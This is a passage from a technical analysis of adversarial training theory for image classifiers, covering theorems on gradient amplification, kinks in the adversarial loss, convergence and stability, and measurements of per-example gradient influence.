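The shrinking term in Theorem 4 contains exp(2A) − exp(A), which factors into exp(A) · (exp(A) − 1). According to the appendix, exp(A) is the growth of the loss derivative, which cannot exceed 1/(1−p). The factor exp(A) − 1 comes from the length of δ, because the layer's parameter gradient contains x + δ.

If the attack has no budget, the second factor has no fixed upper limit, but it does not grow exponentially for long. The loss derivative stays below 1, so each step is at most α‖∇ₓz‖ long. The whole perturbation is therefore at most β‖∇ₓz‖ long, and its length grows at most in proportion to the attack strength. For the boundary example in the table, the fall in margin rises from 7 to 31 after the doubling, whereas under the approximation it would rise from 12.8 to 5,960.

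With exact values, the shrinking term equals η‖∇_h z‖² multiplied by (1−p′)(m−m′), where p′ is the confidence after the attack. Leaving out the common factor η‖∇_h z‖², the two examples compare as follows:

| β‖∇ₓz‖² | Boundary example: Theorem 4 | Exact | Confident example: Theorem 4 | Exact | Ratio of the two: Theorem 4 | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 47 | 7.0 | 0.0041 | 0.0041 | 12,000 | 1,700 |
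| 32 | 8.9 million | 31 | 0.033 | 0.053 | 270 million | 590 |

After the correction, the boundary example still has about 1,700 times the effect of the confident one under the weaker attack, but this imbalance has ordinary causes. The boundary example's loss derivative after the attack is 42 times as large, and most of that gap (a factor of 25) existed before the attack. The unnormalised attack also lowers the boundary example's margin by 40 times as much. Increasing the attack strength reduces the imbalance.

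A perturbation budget would largely remove the second cause. Once both perturbations reach an ℓ2 budget of ε, they have the same length, so two examples with equally long logit gradients lose the same amount of margin. The standard settings of Mądry and colleagues don't fit the argument that training attacks are too weak to reach the budget, and neither does the PGD attack that Cheng and colleagues used to train the networks in which they measured dominant examples. That attack took 20 steps of ε/10, enough to cover the budget twice. Hou, Gao and Liu, in *Fine-Grained Iterative Adversarial Attacks with Limited Computation Budget*, also describe adversarial training as critically dependent on strong iterative attacks.

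### Normalised attacks

Cheng and colleagues treat normalised attacks in Theorem 5 by rescaling the perturbation from Theorem 2 to a length C that is roughly proportional to the number of steps. The rescaling is exact for an ℓ2 attack on a two-class network with frozen gates, because the normalised and unnormalised attacks move along the same line. For an ℓ∞ attack it is a rough approximation, because the sign of the gradient generally points in a different direction from the gradient.

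The rescaling replaces the factor exp(A) − 1 with C(exp(A) − 1)/‖δ‖, where δ is the unnormalised perturbation. For strong attacks, the paper estimates the part that varies between examples as

exp(A) / ‖δ‖ ≈ ‖∇ₓL‖ · exp(β‖∇ₓz‖² · (H_z − g_z²))

The new exponent contains H_z − g_z² in place of H_z. In terms of confidence,

H_z − g_z² = p(1−p) − (1−p)² = (1−p)(2p−1)

This is zero at p = 0.5, reaches its maximum of 0.125 at p = 0.75 and falls back to zero as p approaches 1. Its maximum is half that of H_z. The paper therefore concludes that normalised attacks favour examples with large gradients that are "neither too confident nor too unconfident".

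Under this formula, with β‖∇ₓz‖² = 8, the exponential factor in the worked example is 2.7 at p = 0.75, 1.17 at p = 0.98 and exactly 1 at p = 0.5. The exponential therefore no longer amplifies the boundary example (p = 0.5), which had the largest amplification under the unnormalised attack. Only the factor ‖∇ₓL‖ still increases its relative weight, because its loss gradient was larger to begin with. Cheng and colleagues present this result as a benefit of normalisation, which reduces the imbalance between examples. The result also means that the strong form of their main claim applies only to an attack that standard adversarial training does not use.

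The weaker claim has a problem of its own. The estimate of ‖δ‖ behind it assumes that the perturbation grows like exp(β‖∇ₓz‖²g_z²). But according to a lemma in the same appendix, the eigenvalue that drives the growth is H_z‖∇ₓz‖², so the exponent should contain H_z instead of g_z². The two quantities are equal only at p = 0.5. With the correct eigenvalue, the exponentials cancel and leave

(exp(A) − 1) / ‖δ‖ = p · ‖∇ₓz‖

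for an attack of any strength. Theorem 5 then contains no exponential amplification at all, and the peak at p = 0.75 disappears.

Let s = C‖∇ₓz‖ be the amount by which the normalised attack lowers the margin. The shrinking term in Theorem 5 becomes η‖∇_h z‖² · s · (1−p)(1 + s·p), where (1−p)(1 + s·p) is the same factor that the gradient-penalty approximation gives for a linear classifier. The exact factor is again σ(s − m), so adversarial training does reweight samples, but the factor is bounded.

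### How well the formulas fit real networks

To check Theorem 3, Cheng and colleagues trained sixteen small ReLU networks adversarially on MNIST. Five were fully connected networks with one to five layers, five were convolutional networks with one to five convolutional layers, and six were versions with skip connections, which carry a layer's input past it. For each example, they compared the predicted change in the logit's input gradient with the measured change. The relative error averaged 0.097 across the networks and was highest, at 0.27, for a four-layer fully connected network.

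Two choices in the test make this result less informative than it looks. First, the average covers only the 90% of examples with the smallest errors. It excludes the rest because changes in gating states made the calculation unstable for some examples, for instance by causing a division by zero.

The second choice is more serious, because the attack maximised squared error instead of cross-entropy. The formula fails for cross-entropy because the loss's second derivative with respect to the network's output changes and its first derivative is bounded. Squared error has a constant second derivative and an unbounded first derivative, so the test removed both causes of failure. Freezing the gates as well reduced the error to below 0.0001 in almost every network, as expected when both of the derivation's approximations hold by construction. The 0.097 therefore measures the error from ignoring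 changes in gating states, for the examples where that error was smallest.

A separate check of Theorem 2 did use cross-entropy. In the eight fully connected networks, with and without skip connections, the predicted perturbation differed from the real one by at most 5.5%, and by at most 0.05% when the gates were frozen. Such close agreement suggests the attacks were weak. For a linear logit and an example with p = 0.98, an error of 0.05% corresponds to an A of about 0.055, or an amplification of less than 6%. The boundary example from the worked calculation, with A = 2, would have shown an error of more than 80%. The check therefore supports the formula when exp(A) is close to 1, but not when amplification is large enough for a few examples to dominate.

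A third test gave stronger evidence of rapid growth. The authors trained three larger networks, VGG-11, AlexNet and ResNet-18, on clean MNIST digits, then attacked them using up to 500 unnormalised steps with no limit on the perturbation's size. As the attack progressed towards changing the predicted class, the perturbation and the gradient of the loss with respect to the input both grew approximately exponentially.

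This result is compatible with the ceiling on the loss derivative. An example that starts at p = 0.9999 has a loss derivative of 0.0001, which can grow 5,000-fold to 0.5 by the time the example reaches the decision boundary, and can then at most double. The large growth therefore happens to examples that the network classified confidently at the start.

### From larger perturbations to oscillation

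Theorem 6 is meant to connect these perturbations to unstable training. The attack changes a layer's output by Δh = Wᵀδ, and Cheng and colleagues expand the loss to second order in this change:

L(h + Δh) ≈ L(h) + g_h·Δh + ½ Δhᵀ H_h Δh

Here H_h is the Hessian of the loss with respect to h. The perturbation δᵢ of the i-th input coordinate reaches the layer through one row of weights, Wᵢ. Picking out the terms that contain this row gives a quadratic part,

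½ δᵢ² · Wᵢ H_h Wᵢᵀ

so the perturbation contributes a curvature of δᵢ²H_h in the direction of these weights. If δᵢ grows exponentially during the attack, this contribution does too. Cheng and colleagues combine this with the standard result that parameters oscillate along directions of sufficiently high curvature, and infer that adversarial training makes oscillation more likely.

They acknowledge that they "do not directly prove" an increase in the largest eigenvalue of the parameter Hessian, the quantity the standard result requires. They call training on adversarial examples "somewhat equivalent" to boosting the influence of the Hessian, and support this idea by measuring how much the gradient changes per unit of weight change in two MNIST networks.

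Theorem 6 omits a substantial step by treating the rest of the loss as constant when Wᵢ changes, even though the clean output h also depends on Wᵢ through the input xᵢ. Before the attack, the curvature in the direction of Wᵢ is xᵢ²H_h. Afterwards, with the perturbation fixed, it is (xᵢ + δᵢ)²H_h′, where H_h′ is the Hessian at the attacked point. For a pixel with value 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1 and a perturbation of 8/255, the usual budget for CIFAR-10, the squared input goes from 0.25 to 0.28 if the pixel becomes brighter and to 0.22 if it becomes darker. The term δᵢ² alone is only 0.001.

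The change from H_h to H_h′ can matter much more, because H_h′ is proportional to the logit curvature after the attack. In the worked example with β‖∇ₓz‖² = 8, the boundary example's logit curvature falls from 0.25 to 0.0009, while the confident example's rises from 0.020 to 0.050 under the stronger attack. This effect can't be predicted from perturbation length alone, because the example with the longest perturbation can lose almost all of its curvature while an example that stays on the correct side of the boundary gains some.

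Theorem 6 also considers only one example at a time, whereas sharpness depends on the average loss over many. Whether a few examples can make the parameters oscillate along those examples' directions depends on how their curvatures combine with those of the other examples, and none of the six theorems analyses how they combine.

### The claim to explain ten earlier findings

Cheng and colleagues end their 2022 paper by claiming that their proofs explain the findings of ten earlier studies. Four of these studies reported that a sharp loss landscape hampers adversarial training. Cheng and colleagues say Theorem 6 "verifies" this explanation because strengthening the influence of the parameter Hessian is equivalent to sharpening the landscape. Earlier in the paper, however, they say they have not proved this equivalence directly.

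The derivation best matches a study that attributed robust overfitting to the fitting of hard examples. A network is more likely to overfit to low-confidence examples if they have more influence on training, and they still have a large influence under the bounded reweighting that remains after the derivation is corrected. But clean training already gives these examples more influence, and the attack increases the influence of confident examples by a larger proportion.

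Other explanations depend on chains of events that Cheng and colleagues don't test. For instance, to explain vanishing input gradients, they suggest that training oscillates along the directions of a few hard examples, which enlarges the weights in those directions, and that the larger weights make the network overconfident about easy examples. To explain why early stopping reduces overfitting, they suggest that the number of unconfident examples falls as the network becomes robust, so training concentrates on the few that are left. Either account could be true, but the theorems describe a single update at fixed parameters, so they cannot establish how a network changes over thousands of updates. In the abstract of the 2024 version, Cheng and colleagues no longer offer a unified explanation of earlier findings and instead say that the theory makes verifiable predictions.

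## Theorems on convergence and stability

Cheng and colleagues trace oscillation to steep curvature, but oscillation can also come from kinks, which are points where the slope of the loss jumps. The adversarial loss has kinks because a tiny change in the parameters can completely change an example's worst perturbation.

### Where kinks come from

Liu and colleagues illustrate a kink with one parameter θ, one input x = 1 and the loss log(1 + exp(θx)). The attack may move x by up to ε = 0.6. A larger input raises the loss when θ is positive and lowers it when θ is negative, so the worst input is 1.6 for positive θ and 0.4 for negative θ. At θ = 0 the input has no effect on the loss, so every perturbation is equally bad.

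Near θ = 0, the slope of the loss with respect to θ is half the attacked input. The slope therefore jumps from 0.2 just left of zero to 0.8 just right of it, although the loss is continuous. Because several perturbations are equally bad at θ = 0, Danskin's theorem gives no ordinary gradient there.

The second setting in the illustration is ε = 1.2. The worst inputs are −0.2 and 2.2, the slopes are −0.1 and 1.1, and the kink is now the minimum. Gradient descent with a constant step size η cannot settle there. From just right of zero, it overshoots to about −1.1η in one step, then takes about eleven steps of 0.1η to come back. A smaller η shrinks these swings but doesn't end them, whereas in the smooth quadratic case oscillations die out once η falls below 2 divided by the sharpness.

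Sharpness does not predict this kind of oscillation. If we hold the attacked input fixed, as researchers do when they measure sharpness, the second derivative near zero is at most 1.21, well below the threshold 2/η = 20 for η = 0.1.

A deep network's adversarial loss has kinks where two separate perturbations tie for the highest loss. Suppose one perturbation of a photograph raises its loss to 2.00 and a different one raises it to 1.99. A small parameter update can reverse their order, and the attack then switches to the second. The loss changes by about 0.01, but the example's parameter gradient can change a lot because the two altered photographs may activate different units.

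### How far the gradient can jump

To bound the jump, Liu and colleagues assume that the underlying loss is smooth. Its parameter gradient changes by at most C_θ per unit of change in the parameters, and by at most C_x per unit of change in the input. Writing L_ε for the average adversarial loss, they prove that

‖∇L_ε(θ₁) − ∇L_ε(θ₂)‖ ≤ C_θ‖θ₁ − θ₂‖ + 2εC_x

The first term covers the change of parameters with the attacked inputs held fixed. The second covers the switch from one attacked input to another. Both inputs lie within ε of the clean one, so they are at most 2ε apart. The second term remains however close θ₁ and θ₂ are. Liu and colleagues call the resulting abrupt changes gradient scattering. In the one-parameter illustration, C_x is ½ at θ = 0, so the second term equals ε, the size of the jump.

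For an average over many examples, the bound covers the case where all the worst perturbations switch at the same moment. If only one of 50,000 images switches, the average gradient jumps by at most 2εC_x/50,000. In a linear classifier under an ℓ∞ budget, all examples share the same weights, so when a weight changes sign, the attack reverses the corresponding coordinate of every example's perturbation at once. In a network, each image has its own input gradient, so there is no general reason for the perturbations to switch together.

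The second result concerns stochastic gradient descent over T steps, with a constant step size of 1/(C_θ√T). Liu and colleagues assume mini-batch gradients that are correct on average and have bounded variance. For large T and any γ ≥ 2, they obtain

P(‖∇L_ε‖ > γεC_x) < 4 / (γ² − 2γ + 4)

At γ = 2 the right-hand side is 1, so the theorem does not restrict gradients of length 2εC_x. The right-hand side falls to 1/3 at γ = 4 and to 1/21, or 4.8%, at γ = 10. If ε doubles and the threshold gradient length stays the same, γ falls from 10 to 5 and the limit rises to 21%.

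An upper limit cannot establish Liu and colleagues' conclusion that gradients do not vanish in adversarial training. In the illustration with ε = 1.2, gradients do not vanish, since the slopes on either side of the minimum are −0.1 and 1.1. However, they do vanish in logistic regression on data that remain separable under attack, even though that loss also has kinks. In that setting, Feng and Paudice prove that the sum of the examples' factors σ(s − m) shrinks at least as fast as t^(−3/4), where t is the number of steps.

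Neither of Liu and colleagues' results distinguishes between examples. The same constant C_x applies to every example, however sensitive, and the probability concerns the average gradient.

### The role of the norm

Kanai, Yamada and colleagues (2021), in *Smoothness Analysis of Adversarial Training*, object that the gradient bound does not prove that kinks exist, because the bound uses only the fact that both attacked inputs lie within the budget. If the worst input moves by at most C per unit of parameter change, the gradient changes by at most C_θ + C·C_x per unit, and the loss has no kink. The loss in the illustration by Liu and colleagues does have a kink, so the question is where kinks occur.

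For a linear classifier, the smoothness of the adversarial loss depends on the norm used to limit the perturbation. Under an ℓ2 budget, the worst perturbation has length ε and is parallel to the weight vector w. Kanai and colleagues show that it moves by at most ε/r per unit of change in w as long as the length of w stays above r. With ε = 0.5, this bound is 5 when r = 0.1 and 0.05 when r = 10. The loss is therefore smooth except at w = 0, and it becomes smoother as the weights grow.

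Under an ℓ∞ budget of ε, the worst perturbation lies at a corner of a cube. It stays at that corner as long as no weight changes sign, and the bound on how fast the gradient changes is the same as in clean training. When a weight changes sign, the perturbation jumps by 2ε in that coordinate.

Kanai and colleagues extend part of this analysis to general models. The adversarial loss is locally smooth where the worst perturbation lies strictly inside the budget or on the boundary of an ℓ2 budget. But their analysis implies that flattening the loss with respect to the input tends to make its parameter gradient change faster. This is because, if the loss around an image forms a dome, a small tilt moves the top much further when the dome is nearly flat than when it is sharply curved. A defence that flattens the loss around each image may therefore make the image's worst perturbation less predictable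 from one update to the next.

Under an ℓ2 budget, the adversarial loss can still have kinks where two distant perturbations both maximise the loss. In linear regression with squared error, let r be an example's residual, the prediction minus the target, and let s be the most the attack can change the prediction. The example's adversarial loss is then (|r| + s)². Its slope with respect to r jumps from −2s to 2s at r = 0, because the attack can push the prediction equally far up or down. An example that the model fits exactly contributes no gradient in clean training, but under attack its loss has a slope of size 2s just to either side of the exact fit.

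Xiao, Qin and colleagues (2022) miss these kinks in *Adaptive Smoothness-weighted Adversarial Training for Multiple Perturbations with Its Stability Analysis*. They conclude that adversarial linear regression with an ℓ2 budget has a kink only where all weights are zero. Their formula combines all residuals into one length before adding the perturbation, which is not equivalent to giving each example its own budget. For two examples with residuals 1 and 0 and s = 1, the separate losses add up to 2² + 1² = 5, while the formula gives (1 + √2)², or about 5.8. The kinks they identify do exist. An ℓ∞ budget creates one wherever a weight is zero, an ℓ1 budget creates them where weights tie in size, and training against several kinds of attack at once produces the kinks of each.

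### A convergence guarantee that rules kinks out

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training*, prove that adversarial training converges approximately even when the attack is inexact. They first define how inexact it is. For an attacked input x̂, their criterion is

c(x̂) = max over allowed x of (x − x̂)·∇ₓL(x̂)

This is the largest further increase in loss that the gradient at x̂ predicts for any move within the budget. It is zero if the gradient vanishes or if x̂ already sits at the corner towards which the gradient points. The theorem requires c(x̂) ≤ δ and makes three assumptions:

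- The parameter gradient changes smoothly with both the parameters and the input, and the input gradient changes smoothly with the parameters.
- Within the budget around each example, the loss is strongly concave in the input, meaning that it curves downwards by at least μ > 0 in every direction.
- The variance of the mini-batch gradient is at most ν².

With a suitable step size and enough steps, the expected squared length of the gradient, averaged over T steps, is then at most

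4ν√(CΔ/T) + 2C_x²δ/μ

Here Δ is the gap between the initial loss and the lowest possible loss, and C is the smoothness constant of the adversarial loss. The first term shrinks as training gets longer. The second is the error left by the inexact attack, and more training does not reduce it. For example, with C_x = 1, μ = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, the second term is 0.2, which allows gradients with a typical length of about 0.45.

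The second assumption, that the loss is strongly concave in the perturbation, accounts for both the convergence and the form of the leftover error. It gives the loss a single peak within the budget, so two perturbations cannot tie for the maximum. An attack that meets the criterion lies within √(δ/μ) of that peak, so the error in the parameter gradient is at most C_x√(δ/μ). The mixed second derivatives with respect to parameters and inputs are the same in either order, so C_x bounds both how fast the parameter gradient changes with the input and how fast the input gradient changes with the parameters. The peak therefore moves by at most C_x/μ per unit change in the parameters. Substituting this rate into the formula of Kanai and colleagues gives the smoothness constant C = C_θ + C_x²/μ.

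Wang and colleagues justify strong concavity by pointing to a connection with another form of robust optimisation, but strong concavity cannot hold for a ReLU network trained with cross-entropy. As long as the same units stay active, the logits are linear in the input, and cross-entropy is convex in the logits. The loss is therefore convex in the input within each such region, so the guarantee does not cover the networks for which practitioners need it.

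Wang and colleagues pair the theorem with a schedule that begins with weak attacks and strengthens them. The bound does not justify starting with weak attacks, since a smaller δ always lowers it. In their experiments on CIFAR-10 with a wide residual network, however, the schedule raised accuracy under 20-step PGD from 45.8% to 48.7%, while clean accuracy fell from 87.3% to 85.0%.

The theorem averages over examples, but the schedule attacks some examples for more steps than others. It stops attacking an example once that example's criterion value falls below a threshold, which starts at 0.5. The value is proportional to the loss's input gradient, so it contains the factor 1−p, where p is the probability the model assigns to the correct class. For a linear classifier, if the full attack lowers every margin by 2 and each step is ε/4, an example with p = 0.99 before the attack meets the threshold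 after one step, while one with p = 0.5 needs three.

The two examples' influence on the parameters then differs by a factor of about 50, as in clean training. A full attack would reduce that factor to about 13. This calculation omits the random starting point used in the experiments, but it suggests that the schedule preserves an imbalance early in training that ordinary adversarial training reduces. More equal influence therefore does not easily explain the improvement in robust accuracy.

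### Logistic regression with any constant step size

For logistic regression, the attack is exact and the loss has the closed form given earlier, so Feng and Paudice can analyse training without assuming that kinks are absent. They consider full-batch gradient descent from zero weights on data that remain separable under an ℓ∞ attack. The earlier proof by Li and colleagues covers only step sizes that shrink exponentially with the square root of the input dimension, and its bound on the remaining error in direction falls like 1/√(ln t). Feng and Paudice remove that restriction and prove that the rate in their two-example dataset, ln ln t / ln t, is the slowest possible.

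The proof splits w into a component v along the final direction and a component perpendicular to it. Let ρ be the largest robust margin a unit weight vector can achieve. At every step, at least one of the examples that determine the final direction has a robust margin of at most ρv. Its factor is therefore at least ½exp(−ρv), so v grows at least as fast as (1/ρ) ln t, up to a constant. The perpendicular component grows no faster than a multiple of ln ln t. The argument also holds for large steps, because the factors shrink fast enough for the sum of squared update lengths to stay finite.

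In the setting of this theorem, late updates come mostly from the examples with the smallest robust margin. A few examples can therefore dominate a linear classifier's updates while its direction still converges.

The loss is less well behaved than the direction. On any fixed dataset, it tends to zero at a rate of about 1/t, ignoring logarithmic factors. Feng and Paudice cite stronger results for clean logistic regression, proved by Wu and colleagues in 2024. With any constant step size, the clean loss eventually stops rising, and a large step size chosen for a run of T steps can reduce it to about 1/T². Feng and Paudice prove that both properties can fail under an ℓ∞ attack.

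### A loss that keeps rising with one example

The mechanism appears in two dimensions with a single example x = (2, 0.1), label +1, a budget of ε = 1.5 and a step size of η = 1. Once w₁ is positive, the attack reduces the first coordinate to 0.5. The second coordinate is smaller than ε, so the attack can give it the opposite sign to w₂, making it −1.4 when w₂ is positive and 1.6 when w₂ is negative. Each update adds ηλ times the attacked input to w, where λ is the example's factor σ(s − m), so it always pushes w₂ towards zero and often past it.

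The table gives the first steps, calculated from the closed-form loss. At w = 0, Feng and Paudice treat the sign of each weight as zero, so the first update uses the clean input.

| Step | w₁ | w₂ | Factor λ | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.693 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.39 | 0.501 |
| 2 | 1.20 | −0.50 | 0.55 | 0.801 |
| 3 | 1.47 | 0.38 | 0.45 | 0.596 |
| 4 | 1.70 | −0.25 | 0.39 | 0.493 |
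| 5 | 1.89 | 0.37 | 0.40 | 0.504 |
| 6 | 2.09 | −0.18 | 0.32 | 0.385 |
| 7 | 2.25 | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.416 |

The loss falls over the long run but rises at steps 2, 5 and 7. Each time, w₂ crosses zero and lands far enough on the other side to reduce the margin by more than the change in w₁ increases it.

The pull on w₂ is −1.4λ on one side of zero and 1.6λ on the other, a jump of 3λ, or 2ελ. The jump is proportional to the example's own factor λ, so it shrinks as the robust margin grows and λ falls. Smaller jumps still do harm because the benefit of each update shrinks with them. When w₂ starts close to zero, crossing zero lowers the robust margin by (ε² − 0.1²)ηλ = 2.24ηλ, while the growth of w₁ raises it by only (2 − ε)²ηλ = 0.25ηλ. Both changes are proportional to ηλ, so reducing the step size η or the factor λ does not change which is larger. Since w₂ keeps returning close to zero, the loss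 rises repeatedly during its overall decline.

With ε = 0.5, a single small coordinate no longer has this effect, because the growth of w₁ adds 2.25ηλ to the margin and crossing zero reduces it by only 0.24ηλ. But if twenty such coordinates cross together, they reduce the margin by 4.8ηλ, which again exceeds the gain. A moderate number of coordinates with values smaller than ε is therefore enough to make the loss sometimes rise.

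The full theorem uses an example with far more coordinates. For any ε between 0 and 2 and any number of steps T above 64/ε, there is a dataset on which the loss after T steps exceeds a positive constant that depends only on ε, whatever fixed step size is chosen. The dataset again consists of one example, whose first coordinate is 2 and whose other 16T⁴ coordinates all equal 1/(4T²). For ε = 1 and T = 100, that is 1.6 billion coordinates of 1/40,000 each, whereas a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 coordinates.

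Every step size fails because the dimension is enormous. With ε = 1 and T = 100, a step size below about 0.007 is too small to bring the loss under 0.06 in the time available. With a sufficiently large step size, the first coordinate adds at most 400η to the margin, but the small coordinates together subtract at least 5,000η. The constant that holds for every T is much weaker. In the proof for small step sizes, it is ln(1 + ε/192), which is only 0.005 for ε = 1. The theorem therefore rules out a guarantee that covers all datasets, but it does not predict slow training on ordinary images. The argument also relies on the ℓ∞ norm, as the analysis of Kanai and colleagues would suggest.

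The construction contains only one example, so uneven influence between examples cannot cause its oscillations. When there are several examples, uneven influence can still determine which ones contribute most to a jump. In a linear classifier, the average pull on a weight jumps by 2ε times the average factor when that weight crosses zero. For the earlier pair of examples with margins 0 and 4 and a shift of 2, the boundary example supplies 88% of the jump. Feng and Paudice do not analyse how the jump is divided among examples, and their theorem about the rising loss does not depend on it.

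### Replacing one training example

Algorithmic stability measures how much the trained model changes after replacing one training example and retraining. Its strictest form, uniform stability, takes the worst case over datasets, replacements and test inputs. This property differs from stable optimisation, because an algorithm can oscillate during training and still be uniformly stable if two runs on nearly identical data oscillate in nearly the same way.

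Researchers use uniform stability to limit the generalisation gap, the difference between the expected loss on new data and the loss on the training data. Xiao and colleagues apply a known result for stochastic gradient descent to adversarial training. Let n be the number of training examples and G the greatest length that any example's parameter gradient can have. If the adversarial loss is convex and smooth in the parameters and the step size η is small enough, the expected gap is at most

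2G²ηT/n

This bound comes from comparing two runs that draw examples in the same random order from datasets that differ in one example. With a smooth convex loss, a step on an example that both datasets share never moves the runs further apart. Each step has probability 1/n of using the replaced example, which adds at most 2ηG to the distance between the runs. After T steps, the expected distance is therefore at most 2ηGT/n, and multiplying by G bounds the expected difference in loss by 2ηG²T/n.

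If each step uses one example, T/n is the number of epochs. With G = 1, η = 0.01 and 100 epochs, the bound is 2. A two-class model that assigns both labels equal probability has a loss of 0.69, so the bound is of little use for a run that long. The bound grows with training time, which is consistent with robust overfitting, but the same formula applies to clean training, so it cannot explain why adversarial training overfits more.

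Xiao and colleagues assume, as Wang and colleagues do, that the loss is μ-strongly concave in the input, which makes the adversarial loss smooth. If μ is close to zero, so is the permitted step size. Xiao and colleagues use the differences in smoothness between ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks to give each type of attack its own step size. This explicitly reweights the types of attack, but every example still gets the same step size under a given attack.

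Without smoothness, shared examples can drive the two runs apart. In the two-coordinate example, suppose one run has w₂ = 0.01 and the other has w₂ = −0.01, both with a factor of 0.4. After one step on the same unreplaced example, the values are −0.55 and 0.63, so the distance between them has grown from 0.02 to 1.18. A clean step would have moved both values in the same direction and left the distance almost unchanged.

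In the general bound, each shared step on a convex loss with kinks can increase the squared distance between the runs by up to 4η²G². Over T steps, shared examples alone can therefore separate the runs by 2ηG√T and their losses by 2ηG²√T. For n = 50,000 and the same 100 epochs, T is 5 million and the loss term is about 45, compared with 2 for the smooth bound. The term does not contain n, so collecting more data does not reduce it. It is only an upper limit, and actual runs may stay much closer together.

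The bound uses the same constant G for every example, so a single example with a very large gradient raises it for the whole dataset. The proof of the smooth bound also gives a finer result. In a smooth convex problem with small enough steps, replacing one example moves the trained model by at most η times the sum of the gradient norms of the original and its replacement, over the steps that draw them. Replacing an example whose gradients are always small therefore changes the model little, unless the replacement has large gradients. This guarantee fails when the loss is not smooth, because updates on the examples that both datasets share can then enlarge even a tiny initial difference.

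## Measurements of per-example gradients during training

The convergence theorems apply the same constants to every example, so they cannot show whether a few examples dominate real training. Several groups have tested this by measuring the gradients and losses of individual examples. Their evidence comes from small-image classifiers trained on MNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 or SVHN (photographed house numbers), and doesn't cover large vision models or language models. The groups also measured influence in different ways, and their results conflict less when compared only with others that use the same measure.

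### Examples with a large amplification exponent

Cheng and colleagues tested their claim on AlexNet and VGG-11, two convolutional networks they had trained on MNIST against PGD. They attacked each digit with 100 unnormalised steps of size 0.02 and no perturbation budget, then computed the added gradient, g_adv − g_clean. They compared its length with three properties of the example: the logit curvature H_z, the product H_z‖∇ₓz‖², and Â, the amplification exponent summed over the actual attack steps. Their second measure of influence was the size of the extra change the attack causes in the logit's input gradient, the quantity in Theorem 3. Examples with larger values of any of the three properties usually scored higher on both measures.

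This ordering agrees with the theory, but it would also appear without exponential growth. For two classes, the attack raises the size of the loss derivative from 1−p to 1−p′, an increase of p − p′. If the attack lowers the margin by a small amount s, the increase is approximately p(1−p)s, or H_z·s, where H_z is the logit curvature. Any weak attack therefore increases the derivative most for examples with a large logit curvature. To detect exponential amplification, one would have to check how fast the effect grows with the exponent.

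The second measure is also linked by definition to the properties it is compared with. It multiplies the change in the logit's input gradient by that gradient, so a longer gradient gives a larger result even when the change is the same.

The result for Â needs a different reading from the one in the paper, because Â reflects how many times the loss derivative grows and not how large it becomes. Three hypothetical digits, all pushed to p′ = 0.02 by the attack, show the consequence:

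| Clean confidence p | Â | Loss derivative, clean → attacked | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 3.89 | 0.02 → 0.98 | 0.96 |
| 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.50 → 0.98 | 0.48 |
| 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.95 → 0.98 | 0.03 |

All three examples have the same loss derivative after the attack. The first has by far the largest Â and the largest increase because the network classified it confidently before the attack. The third was already misclassified, so it increases very little. A test based on Â and the added gradient therefore finds the examples whose gradients the attack increases most, which are not necessarily those that contribute most to the update.

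Cheng and colleagues also trained the two networks with a normalised attack but tested them with an unnormalised one. The added gradients they measured therefore differ from those used to train the networks, and probably exaggerate the differences between examples.

### Alignment with the average gradient

In a separate test on the same networks, Cheng and colleagues examined whether examples with a large Â also determine the direction of the average added gradient. Using attacks of 100, 150 and 200 steps, they computed the cosine similarity between each example's added gradient and the average over examples. A cosine of 1 means that two vectors point the same way, and 0 means they are perpendicular. The average pointed in a similar direction to the added gradients of examples with large Â, and they concluded that those examples dominate the optimisation direction.

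Cosine similarity shows whether an example pulls with the average or against it, but it ignores how hard the example pulls. The length of the average can be written as

‖average‖ = (1/n) · Σᵢ ‖Δgᵢ‖ · cos θᵢ

where Δgᵢ is the added gradient of example i and θᵢ is its angle to the average. Each example's contribution is thus its length multiplied by its cosine.

Suppose 101 examples have added gradients of length 1. One points exactly along a direction u. The other 100 each have a component of 0.3 along u, and their components perpendicular to u cancel in pairs, so the average points along u. The first example has a cosine of 1 with the average and the others have 0.3, yet the first contributes only about 3% of the average. If its gradient were a hundred times shorter, its cosine would still be 1, but its contribution would be about 0.03%.

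A gradient that really dominates the average can have almost the same cosine with it. For example, if one gradient of length 10 is perpendicular to nine gradients of length 1, which are also perpendicular to each other, the long gradient has a cosine of 0.96 with the average and supplies 92% of it.

Together, the two tests are stronger evidence than the cosines alone. Examples with large Â have added gradients that are longer and better aligned with the average, so each contributes more to it than a typical example does. Whether only a few examples dominate still depends on how many have a large Â. If half the digits did, the average would align with them simply because there are so many. Cheng and colleagues did not calculate the group's share of the average.

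Their average also leaves out the clean gradient, which is part of every adversarial update. They measured networks that had finished training, so the test cannot show whether the same examples kept their influence from one update to the next, or whether the parameters oscillated along those examples' directions.

### Gradient length and variance across the training set

Dabouei, Taherkhani and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Outer Optimization in Adversarial Training*, followed gradients throughout training and measured each example's whole parameter gradient instead of the added part. They trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and VGG-8 on SVHN, using ten-step PGD with ε = 8/255. They estimated two quantities:

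- the mean length μ of an example's parameter gradient
- the variance σ², the average squared distance between an example's gradient and the mean gradient

Dabouei and colleagues found that the mean length and variance of per-example gradients were notably higher in adversarial training than in ordinary training. After they cut the learning rate from 0.1 to 0.01 at epoch 75 of 100, both fell in ordinary training, while in adversarial training the mean length rose and the variance increased sharply.

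They also trained ResNet-18 with different budgets and averaged both quantities over all epochs. The last column of the table is calculated from their figures.

| ε (in units of 1/255) | Mean length μ | Variance σ² | σ²/μ² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary training) | 4.25 | 118.1 | 6.5 |
| 2 | 5.10 | 118.7 | 4.6 |
| 4 | 6.09 | 121.8 | 3.3 |
| 6 | 7.73 | 141.7 | 2.4 |
| 8 | 10.04 | 185.2 | 1.8 |
| 10 | 14.21 | 253.5 | 1.3 |

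Between ε = 0 and ε = 8/255, the mean length of the per-example gradients more than doubles, while their variance grows by only 57%. The ratio of the variance to the squared mean length therefore falls from 6.5 to 1.8. If some examples had equally long gradients in unrelated directions and the rest had zero gradient, a ratio of 6.5 would mean that 15% of the examples supplied all the gradient, and a ratio of 1.8 would mean that 54% did.

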